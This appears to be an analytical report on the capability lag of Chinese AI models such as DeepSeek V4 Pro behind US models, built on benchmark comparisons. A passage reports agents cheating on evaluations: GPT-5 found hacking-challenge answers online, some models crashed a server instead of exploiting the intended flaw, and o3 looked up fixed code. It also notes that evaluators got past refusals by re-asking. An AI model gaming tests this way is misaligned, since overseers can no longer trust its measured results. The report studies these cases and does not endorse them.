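| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 3.3 |

V3.1 was furthest behind in hacking. GPT-5 solved nearly three-quarters of the tasks in Cybench, and V3.1 solved two-fifths. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the contestant has to break into a system or search through files to find a secret string.

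NIST said in its summary that the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 in software engineering and hacking. That matches the relative gap on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1 (a difference of 12 percentage points). But it understates the gap in hacking, where GPT-5 solved 84% more Cybench tasks than V3.1 and Opus 4 solved 82% more CVE-Bench tasks.

V3.1 was closest on the multiple-choice tests. The near tie on MMLU-Pro means little, because every model except gpt-oss scored between 89% and 90.2%. The percentages understate the gap in mathematics. On the AIME-style problems, V3.1 was 14 points behind GPT-5, half the gap on CVE-Bench, but the odds ratio was the same on both tests.

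V3.1 was a much better agent than R1. GPT-5's odds of solving a SWE-bench task were five times R1's but only 1.4 times V3.1's. On Cybench, the ratio fell from 14 to 4. METR had guessed in March that basic training for agent work would help R1 considerably, and DeepSeek did much of that training for V3.1. Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* (2025) quotes the launch announcement, in which DeepSeek promised better tool use and stronger performance on multi-step tasks.

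Outside agent work, V3.1 barely improved on R1-0528. In CAISI's tests it scored ten points higher on SWE-bench Verified, but two points lower on GPQA and one point lower on the SMT mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports that Artificial Analysis gave V3.1 a score of 60 on its Intelligence Index and R1 a score of 59. The 59 was presumably for R1-0528 on a harder version of the index, since R1-0528 had scored 68 in the spring.

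V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of the eight tests and lost the two on hacking. That August, DeepSeek was still ahead of the leading American developer in models that anyone could download.

### A lag for V3.1

In September, CAISI reported score gaps but did not give a headline estimate of the lag in months. Its choice of US models made the lag difficult to estimate from the scores, because none of the four was more than three months older than V3.1. If V3.1 was further behind than that, the test did not include a US model at its level.

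Opus 4 is the closest match to V3.1. V3.1 beat it on both mathematics tests and, by half a point, on GPQA, but lost on the other five tests. Averaging the logarithms of the odds of success, with equal weight for hacking, software, science and knowledge, and mathematics, gives Opus 4 odds about 1.25 times V3.1's and GPT-5 odds about twice V3.1's. V3.1 had therefore not quite reached the level of Opus 4, which was released on 22 May, so it was more than three months behind.

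Opus 4 was probably not the best US model in May. Epoch scores OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, almost four points higher. If that is right, V3.1 was below the level the frontier had reached four months earlier. CAISI's own numbers don't show how much earlier than that a US model first matched V3.1.

Epoch's index covers older US models and can give an actual figure. The following table applies the same rule to each release, without the one-point allowance for ties. The last column repeats the calculation at the two ends of the model's likely range of scores, keeping the US scores fixed:

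| Model | Release | ECI score (range) | Lag in months | Lag across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 (139.0–143.8) | 6 | 2–6 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 138.5 (135.1–143.0) | 8½ | 5–11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.1 (142.8–147.0) | 6½ | 4–7½ |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 (141.0–147.2) | 7½ | 5–12 |

Epoch's score for V3.1 looks too low. It is below R1-0528's and slightly below the original R1's, but CAISI found V3.1 the best of the three. Epoch's entry does not separate V3.1's "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes, so results from the weaker mode may have pulled the score down.

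V3.1's lag doesn't depend much on its exact score. R1's score is 139.3, so all three models fall between o1-preview and o1, and any score in that interval gives V3.1 the same lag of eight and a half months. If V3.1 was level with o1, the lag falls to five months, because o1 stayed at the frontier until March. Five to nine months is a reasonable estimate for V3.1, and the upper half of that range is more likely.

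DeepSeek's lag grew quickly after R1 because the US frontier advanced faster than DeepSeek's models did. R1 came out six weeks after o1 and scored slightly below it. Seven months later, DeepSeek still had no model clearly above o1 on Epoch's scores, while the US frontier had gained almost eight points, moving from o1 to GPT-5.

### Was the comparison fair to DeepSeek?

The main technical criticism concerned software engineering. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) compared CAISI's scores for V3.1 with DeepSeek's own. The results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam agreed within the usual margin of error, but CAISI's SWE-bench Verified score was far too low. They blamed a weak harness, the software that gives the model a task, runs its commands and returns the results. In their view, the harness matters as much as the model on such tests, so CAISI had understated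 DeepSeek's performance on one of the most important benchmarks.

V3.1 can score higher than it did in CAISI's tests. Codesota's *DeepSeek-V3.1*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists 66.0% for the model, 11 points above CAISI's 54.8%. But CAISI's set-up seems to have lowered GPT-5's score by about as much. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 at its launch, 12 points above CAISI's 63.0%. The gap between the two models is eight points in CAISI's tests and nine on the higher figures, so CAISI's set-up did not make V3.1 look much further behind GPT-5.

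OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark (0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 0.16), had tests that reject correct solutions. If neither GPT-5 nor V3.1 passed any of these faulty tasks, removing them would widen the gap between the two models from eight points to ten.

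OpenAI also warns that models may have seen the solutions in training, since the tasks come from public software projects. It is hard to know which model that would favour.

Chance matters about as much as the faulty tasks. CAISI's logs for SWE-bench Verified cover 498 tasks with one attempt each. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

or about 2.2 percentage points for either model. For the difference between two independent scores, the 95% margin is about six points, so the true gap could be anywhere from two points to 14. (The models did the same tasks, which probably makes the real margin somewhat smaller.) The 34-point gap on Cybench is far less likely to be a fluke, even with only 40 tasks.

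CAISI later found a different problem in its agent tests that had helped some of the US models. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations*, published in December 2025, describes a search of old test logs for solutions that broke the intended rules. On Cybench, GPT-5 had found the secret string or a published walkthrough online in three cases. CAISI found no such successes by R1 or R1-0528. Even if GPT-5 lost all credit for three of the 40 tasks, its score would fall from 73.5% to 66%, still 26 points above V3.1's.

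On CVE-Bench, several US models, including Opus 4, produced the required effect on the server without exploiting the intended flaw. One flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The log analysis covered 15 CVE-Bench tasks, so each task is worth nearly seven points, and Opus 4's one-point lead over GPT-5 on that benchmark is too small to be meaningful. NIST does not name GPT-5 among the models that used these loopholes, and GPT-5 was 29 points ahead of V3.1.

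On SWE-bench Verified, agents had internet access to install software, and o3 twice used that access to look up a later version of the code it was supposed to repair. CAISI found no successful cheating on this benchmark by GPT-5, Opus 4 or R1-0528. It said it was changing its set-up and would adopt a version of CVE-Bench with the loopholes closed.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, called CAISI's evaluation a political attack and pointed to the triumphant statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that accompanied it. Most of the essay is about security, but two of its complaints affect the capability results. Hartford says that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce the tests on its private benchmarks, and that CAISI compared DeepSeek with too few open models, leaving out Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral.

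The complaint about private benchmarks is partly fair for CVE-Bench, because CAISI used a non-public version with extra tasks. But anyone can rerun Cybench, SWE-bench Verified, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and the largest gap was on Cybench. Private tasks are also harder to train on. The missing open models matter more for the security findings than for the lag, because the lag is measured against the best US models, and Llama was no longer one of them.

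CAISI's researchers called the findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI left V3.1's disputed SWE-bench score unchanged in its December 2025 table. But in its next DeepSeek evaluation, of V4, CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA result and published its scores next to DeepSeek's, according to NIST.

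### V3.2

DeepSeek made stronger claims for V3.2. Its launch announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* (2025), said that V3.2 performed at the level of GPT-5 and that V3.2-Speciale, a variant for harder reasoning, rivalled Gemini 3 Pro. These claims imply a lag of just under four months for V3.2 and 13 days for V3.2-Speciale, based on how long GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had been out.

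Epoch AI's results do not support parity between V3.2 and GPT-5. V3.2 scores 144.6, and even the top of its range, 147.2, is below GPT-5's 150. The US frontier passed V3.2's level when OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, a lag of seven and a half months for DeepSeek. Epoch lists results from DeepSeek's own service and from a copy hosted by the American company Fireworks, so poor hosting could explain only part of the shortfall.

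The difference was largest on very hard mathematics. V3.2 solved about 2% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a held-out benchmark that Epoch runs itself. That is one problem out of roughly 50. A score so close to zero can't be converted into a lag in months, but it is far below what V3.2's results in competition mathematics would suggest. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, so the comparison with its models needs some caution. *How far behind are open models* lists this access as a possible source of bias in favour of closed models.

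DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 had narrower knowledge than frontier commercial models, needed more tokens and did worse on the most complex tasks, The Decoder reported. DeepSeek planned to close the knowledge gap with more pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. R1-0528 had relied on post-training alone, which improved its exam scores more than its performance on long tasks.

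Mowshowitz judged V3.2 good for an open model and strongest in mathematics, but behind the frontier and worse in practice than its benchmarks suggested. He asked readers for their experiences with it and received almost no replies. The lack of replies is weak evidence about the model's ability, but it contrasts with the reaction to R1.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the rest of China

By late 2025, DeepSeek's lag was no longer a good measure of China's lag. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 on Epoch's index in July, which put it a little over three months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored slightly lower four months later, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

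The American government's main test of a Chinese model that autumn covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November. CAISI ranked it first among Chinese models but found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, and Kimi scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.8% for V3.1. Kimi scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and seven points higher on each of the mathematics tests. Its 93.1% on the SMT problems was slightly above GPT-5's score. On average across the four areas, calculated as before, Kimi closed a little over a third of the gap between V3.1 and GPT-5.

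These results also give indirect evidence about V3.2, because Epoch scores V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking within half a point of each other. Kimi beat a three-month-old US model on one mathematics test but trailed Opus 4, which was five and a half months old, on all three agent tests. If V3.2 performed similarly on these tests, DeepSeek's claim of a four-month lag was plausible for mathematics contests but too optimistic for agent work.

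Kimi's lag was longer on METR's tests. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*, METR estimated Kimi's time horizon at 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Anthropic had released that model eight months before Kimi, but by the last-day rule the lag is just under seven months.

The same analysis also found that open models were closest to the frontier around the release of R1 and have since fallen further behind on both public and private tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions about which data points to include, and the human authors overruled some. Those choices could shift individual results, but Epoch's scores also show DeepSeek's own lag growing over the same period.

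## How far behind was V4 Pro in April 2026?

When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, the model was 4.5 to 8.5 months behind the US frontier on most overall measures. It came closest in mathematics and science, where it roughly matched a US model less than three months old. It was furthest behind in multi-step hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and large software jobs.

CAISI put the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives three to six months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a British government study of hacking ability, gives four to seven months for recent open-weight models. Readers can also work out a lag from the Intelligence Index score in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026).

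| Measurement | Nearest US models | V4 Pro's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: tests in five areas | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8½ |
| *DeepSeek-V4*: reasoning tests | Above GPT-5.2 (December 2025), below GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3–6 |
| UK AISI: short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 |
| UK AISI: simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | at least 7 |
| Artificial Analysis: Intelligence Index | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 4½ |

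(CAISI rounds its figure down to eight.)

### How CAISI tested V4 Pro

V4 Pro was DeepSeek's first model with a new architecture since V3, and it has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion. CAISI ran it at the highest reasoning setting and otherwise used the settings DeepSeek recommends.

CAISI reported results on nine benchmarks in five areas. It had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. Two of the nine, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, are held-out. In PortBench, which CAISI built, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

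For agent tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple program for issuing commands and reading the results. Each model could use up to a million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking benchmark, and up to half a million on SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI also checked its set-up by repeating DeepSeek's GPQA test, and got 90% compared with the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported. It is therefore unlikely that there was a serious fault in how CAISI ran the model. But GPQA is a multiple-choice exam, so the check gives little evidence about whether the agent program suited V4 Pro.

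These are the results, in per cent, with the overall scores in the last row:

| Area | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 81 | 79 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 78 | 60 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 96 | 91 | 87 |
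| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 79 | 63 | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 100 | 92 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| **All areas** | **IRT score (95% interval)** | **800 ± 28** | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **749 ± 46** |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 eleven weeks before V4 Pro came out, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from March 2026, has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems with that run.

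CAISI's eight-month estimate depends on V4 Pro matching GPT-5's overall score, but CAISI's table omits GPT-5, so readers cannot compare the two models test by test. Random error in V4 Pro's score has little effect on the estimate. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the US frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that pace, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, because V4 Pro's position changes so much from one to the next.

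### Where V4 Pro kept up

In mathematics and science, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6, a leading US model from February. It beat Opus 4.6 by one to five points on all three sets of competition math problems, and was never more than three points behind GPT-5.5 on them. In science, it was two points ahead of Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, which contains olympiad problems and open-ended research questions, and one point behind on GPQA. But scores on most of these tests were close to the ceiling, where even large differences in ability barely show.

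V4 Pro did much worse on three other benchmarks:

- **PortBench:** 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6.
- **ARC-AGI-2:** 46%, against 63%.
- **CTF-Archive-Diamond:** 32%, against 46%. This benchmark consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University.

The hacking score is the least certain of the three. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the score for the full set.

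SWE-bench Verified falls in between. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 in CAISI's tests, but almost level with it in DeepSeek's report, at 80.6% to 80.8%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. V4 Pro scored nearly seven points lower in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's report, while Opus 4.6 scored two points lower.

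V4 Pro's overall score was 199 points below Opus 4.6's, which means Opus 4.6's odds of solving any given task were about three times as high. The table seems to show a smaller difference, since the odds ratio is no higher than two on any benchmark. One reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves half the tasks on a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. A model with three times the odds on every task would solve them 96% and 25% of the time, for an average of about 61%, which is only 11 points higher. Another reason is that CAISI fitted the overall scores to 16 benchmarks, and the table has only nine.

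V4 Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, was 51 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The combined margin of error is about 54 points, so CAISI's data do not clearly show a difference between them. Performing similarly to GPT-5.4 mini does not imply a shorter lag, because that model was well behind the US frontier when it came out.

### DeepSeek's three to six months

DeepSeek's estimate covers less than CAISI's. It is based on standard reasoning benchmarks, such as competition mathematics and programming puzzles. DeepSeek found that V4 Pro did better on these than GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From that it concluded that V4 Pro was about three to six months behind.

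The release dates suggest that V4 Pro's lag on the tests DeepSeek describes was, if anything, slightly shorter than DeepSeek's range. When V4 Pro came out, GPT-5.2 was four and a half months old and Gemini 3 Pro was five months old. V4 Pro had not quite matched GPT-5.4, which was seven weeks old, or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was two months old.

The report's main table, which also covers knowledge, long documents and agent work, gives a mixed picture. These are some of the results, in per cent except where marked:

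| Test | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 88.8 | – | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | – | 3168 | 3052 | 3206 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 38.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 | 57.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 | 37.7 |
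| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| GDPval-AA (office work, Elo) | 1619 | 1674 | 1314 | 1554 |

V4 Pro led all three US models in programming contests, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by at least 15 points on the hardest mathematics. Across the whole table, it beat Opus 4.6 on eight of 21 tests and GPT-5.4 on six of 17, with one tie.

CAISI's summary of these results was that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's own conclusion was less generous. It claimed a lag of three to six months for reasoning and said only that V4 Pro was slightly worse than closed frontier models as an agent. CAISI's summary therefore makes the two organisations' estimates look further apart than they were.

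DeepSeek's internal coding test shows a longer lag than most of its public benchmarks. The company collected about 200 real tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 after quality checks. V4 Pro passed 67% of them, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 passed 47% and Opus 4.5 passed 70%, or 73% with extended reasoning. That places V4 Pro between models from September and November 2025, so it was five to seven months behind. With only 30 tasks, the three-point gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 is one task.

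DeepSeek found no lag on office work in Chinese. Human judges compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks without knowing which model had produced which answer, and V4 Pro won or tied 63% of the time. DeepSeek chose the tasks and ran the comparison, and a Chinese developer may well have put more work into Chinese documents than Anthropic had. The result is relevant to customers in China, but it is weak evidence of how far behind V4 Pro was in general.

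### UK AISI's hacking tests

UK AISI tested V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model at its release. It used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a vulnerability, working out what a compiled program does, or breaking weak cryptography. AISI grades the tasks by the experience they normally require. Eighteen are for a technical person with little security background, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and eight for an expert. Every model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

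V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. The match held when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, so it does not seem to depend on the smaller budget. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reads the result slightly differently in *Import AI 465*, placing V4 Pro somewhere between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Matching it to GPT-5 would give a lag of eight and a half months, the same as in CAISI's evaluation, but that is too long if V4 Pro was better than GPT-5.

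These results are compatible with CAISI's hacking score. CAISI found V4 Pro well behind Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, and V4 Pro performed at the level of Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks.

The second kind of test was an attack on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack requires 32 steps in order across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. V4 Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. This puts V4 Pro at least that far behind the US frontier, and possibly further, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best US hacking model of its time.

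AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The networks had no defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company's network.

AISI may have slightly underestimated both Chinese models, since it did not tune its set-up for them. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but its safety training made little difference because AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

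The headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and the nearly seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on the network. V4 Pro's equivalent lags are five months and at least seven months. Those are closer to an estimate that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, gave before GLM-5.2 came out. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Strait thought open models might be only five to seven months behind.

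### V4 Pro on the general indexes

V4 Pro scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ten points more than V3.2. GPT-5.2 had scored 51 in January, when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index. If the tests were still the same in April, V4 Pro scored one point higher than a model that was four and a half months old. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, scored 57, so the lag was at least two months.

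V4 Pro scored 52 on the index, eight points behind the leader, GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). It also trailed two other Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (released four days earlier) and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which both scored 54. CAISI had called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

*AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026), another aggregate, placed V4 Pro similarly, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, two days after the model's release. But the entry lists only two results, both in mathematics, which was one of V4 Pro's best subjects.

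Epoch AI's data for late May 2026, a month after V4 Pro's release, listed the model but gave it no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep the index stable, Epoch AI only scores models that have results from at least four benchmarks.

Kimi K2.6 is a reasonable stand-in. It was two points ahead of V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index and behind it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report. These are the scores of Kimi K2.6 and the nearest US models in Epoch AI's May data:

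| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 |

Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. It was five months behind counting from the last day on which no US model scored higher, or eight and a half months behind counting from GPT-5's release. The two figures differ because the best US score on the index hardly moved between August and mid-November 2025. Kimi K2.6's score is also uncertain, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3.

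### Was the gap widening?

The gap had grown since R1, but the evidence does not show that it was still growing in the spring of 2026.

The claim that the gap was widening spread through coverage of CAISI's evaluation. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI's chart shows a steadily widening gap, and contrasts it with the Intelligence Index, where the gap looked roughly constant. In its text, CAISI writes that the US frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which suggests a stable lag, and does not say that the gap was widening.

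In personal notes titled *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 describes the two slopes in what appears to be the same chart as similar rather than diverging, with China six to nine months behind.

The scores allow a rough check on whether the US frontier was moving faster. R1 scored about 150 in January 2025, according to the notes, and V4 Pro scored 800 fifteen months later, a rise of about 43 points a month. The US frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so it seems to have moved faster. But that depends heavily on GPT-5.5, since the US rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 in February was only about 33 points a month, slower than the rise from R1 to V4 Pro. (Opus 4.6 may not have been the best US model on CAISI's tests at the time, in which case the true figure is higher.) Because the comparison reverses when one model is added, it is weak evidence of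 a widening gap. In its next result, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a US model only six months older, which is also evidence against a widening gap.

Epoch AI's scores show large swings but no steady increase. The following lags all use the last-day rule:

| Leading Chinese model | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 1½ |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 3 |
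| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 7½ |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 7 |

The gap widened if measured from R1, but not if measured from V3.2. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the 2026 figures are no higher. The average lag of open-weight models rose from a little over three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026, which Epoch AI calls only a slight increase.

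UK AISI, by contrast, reports that the gap in hacking is narrowing. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI has not published the earlier, internal results in detail. V4 Pro alone is weaker evidence of a narrowing gap, because its lag of at least seven months on the simulated network falls within the old range.

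Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months is broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months. McGuire also argues that the lead may be growing, because US companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models. As evidence, McGuire points to the large gains from GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

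Those gains widen the score gap, but they cannot change V4 Pro's lag, which depends on when US models reached V4 Pro's level. If McGuire is right, the effect will appear later, in how long Chinese models take to reach the level of GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calls this delay the forward-looking gap and tries to forecast it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

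Using data up to July 2026, scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's index and that the Chinese trend line will reach that level in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. On the same trend lines, China's lag in July was only six months, so the forecast implies a longer wait for the level that US laboratories reached in April. The forecast depends on the estimated score and assumes that Chinese progress continues in a straight line. scaling01 finds the opposite trend on the Intelligence Index, where the July lag was just under three months and shrinking, and the Chinese line would overtake the American one in late 2027.

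## Why do evaluators give different lags for the same model?

Estimates of V4 Pro's lag run from about two months to eight and a half, mainly because evaluators count different tests and weight them differently. The lag tends to look shorter on public tests, nearly saturated tests and tests that DeepSeek chose for its own launch. It tends to look longer on held-out tests and under test conditions that an evaluator hasn't tuned for open models.

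### V4 Pro's lag in each subject

CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 overall but left GPT-5 out of its table of results. Part of the comparison is still possible, because NIST had published GPT-5's scores on four of the same benchmarks in late 2025. With other evaluators' results filling some of the gaps, the nearest US models in each area are roughly these:

| Area | Nearest US models | V4 Pro's lag in months |
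|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's test, level with Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's short tasks | 5 |
| Software | Above GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, below Opus 4.6 on both tests | 2½–8½ |
| Natural sciences | Opus 4.6 | 2½ |
| Abstract reasoning | Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 5 |
| Mathematics | Opus 4.6 or better | 2½ or less |

The match for abstract reasoning comes from an exchange in the comments on *How far behind are open models*, which compares CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 score for V4 Pro with the official scores of US models from November 2025. CAISI's scores on that test are about six points lower than the official ones, so the five-month lag is, if anything, a slight overestimate.

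Only the software range reaches eight months. V4 Pro also beat GPT-5 on all four benchmarks with published scores for both: 74% to 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA, 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% to 92% on SMT. These results are hard to reconcile with an overall tie. GPT-5 may have done better on PortBench and the hacking test, for which CAISI has published no GPT-5 score. CAISI may also have rerun GPT-5 with newer software that raised its results. Both explanations are plausible, but the eight-month match depends on unpublished scores.

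Developers' own tests usually give shorter lags. Developers choose which benchmarks to highlight in their press releases and blog posts, which now largely define the state of the art (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*).

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how the choice of benchmarks can affect the measured lag. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. But scaling01 notes that the list had no tests of hacking, biology or long documents, and that 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent work. On a preliminary ECI score, which scaling01 calculated mostly from other tests, Kimi K3 was four to five months behind.

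### Weights and saturated tests

CAISI weights its five areas equally. Abstract reasoning has only one benchmark in the published table, ARC-AGI-2, so that test formally counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together.

The choice of weights can decide whether V4 Pro looks level with Opus 4.6 or clearly behind it. The following table averages the logarithms of the odds of success on the nine published benchmarks:

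| Weighting | Opus 4.6's odds divided by V4 Pro's |
|---|---|
| All nine benchmarks equally | 1.06 |
| Four areas equally, without abstract reasoning | 1.13 |
| All five areas equally | 1.27 |
| Four areas equally, without mathematics | 1.55 |

If every benchmark counts equally, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are almost level, because three of the nine benchmarks test mathematics, V4 Pro's best subject. Without those three, Opus 4.6 has a solid lead.

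CAISI's statistical model behaves more like the last row, even though mathematics formally gets a fifth of the weight. Under item response theory, the amount that a task reveals about a model's ability is proportional to

P(1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time, but only about 0.04 for one that it solves 96% of the time. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests, so they have little effect on its overall score.

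Multiplying each benchmark's formal weight by P(1 − P), where P is V4 Pro's published score, gives a rough estimate of each area's actual influence on CAISI's fit. Abstract reasoning accounts for 29%, hacking and software for 25% each, science for 16% and mathematics for 4%. The three tests on which V4 Pro did worst, ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, together account for about two-thirds. The exact shares are uncertain because the calculation treats all tasks in a benchmark as equally hard and leaves out seven benchmarks that CAISI included in its fit but not in its table.

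*A benchmark is a sensor*, an online essay, makes a similar point about Epoch's index. In its example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's ECI score to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within four points, which is more than three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A simple average of percentages, by contrast, still gives a saturated test full weight, which brings the models' averages closer together and makes the lag look shorter.

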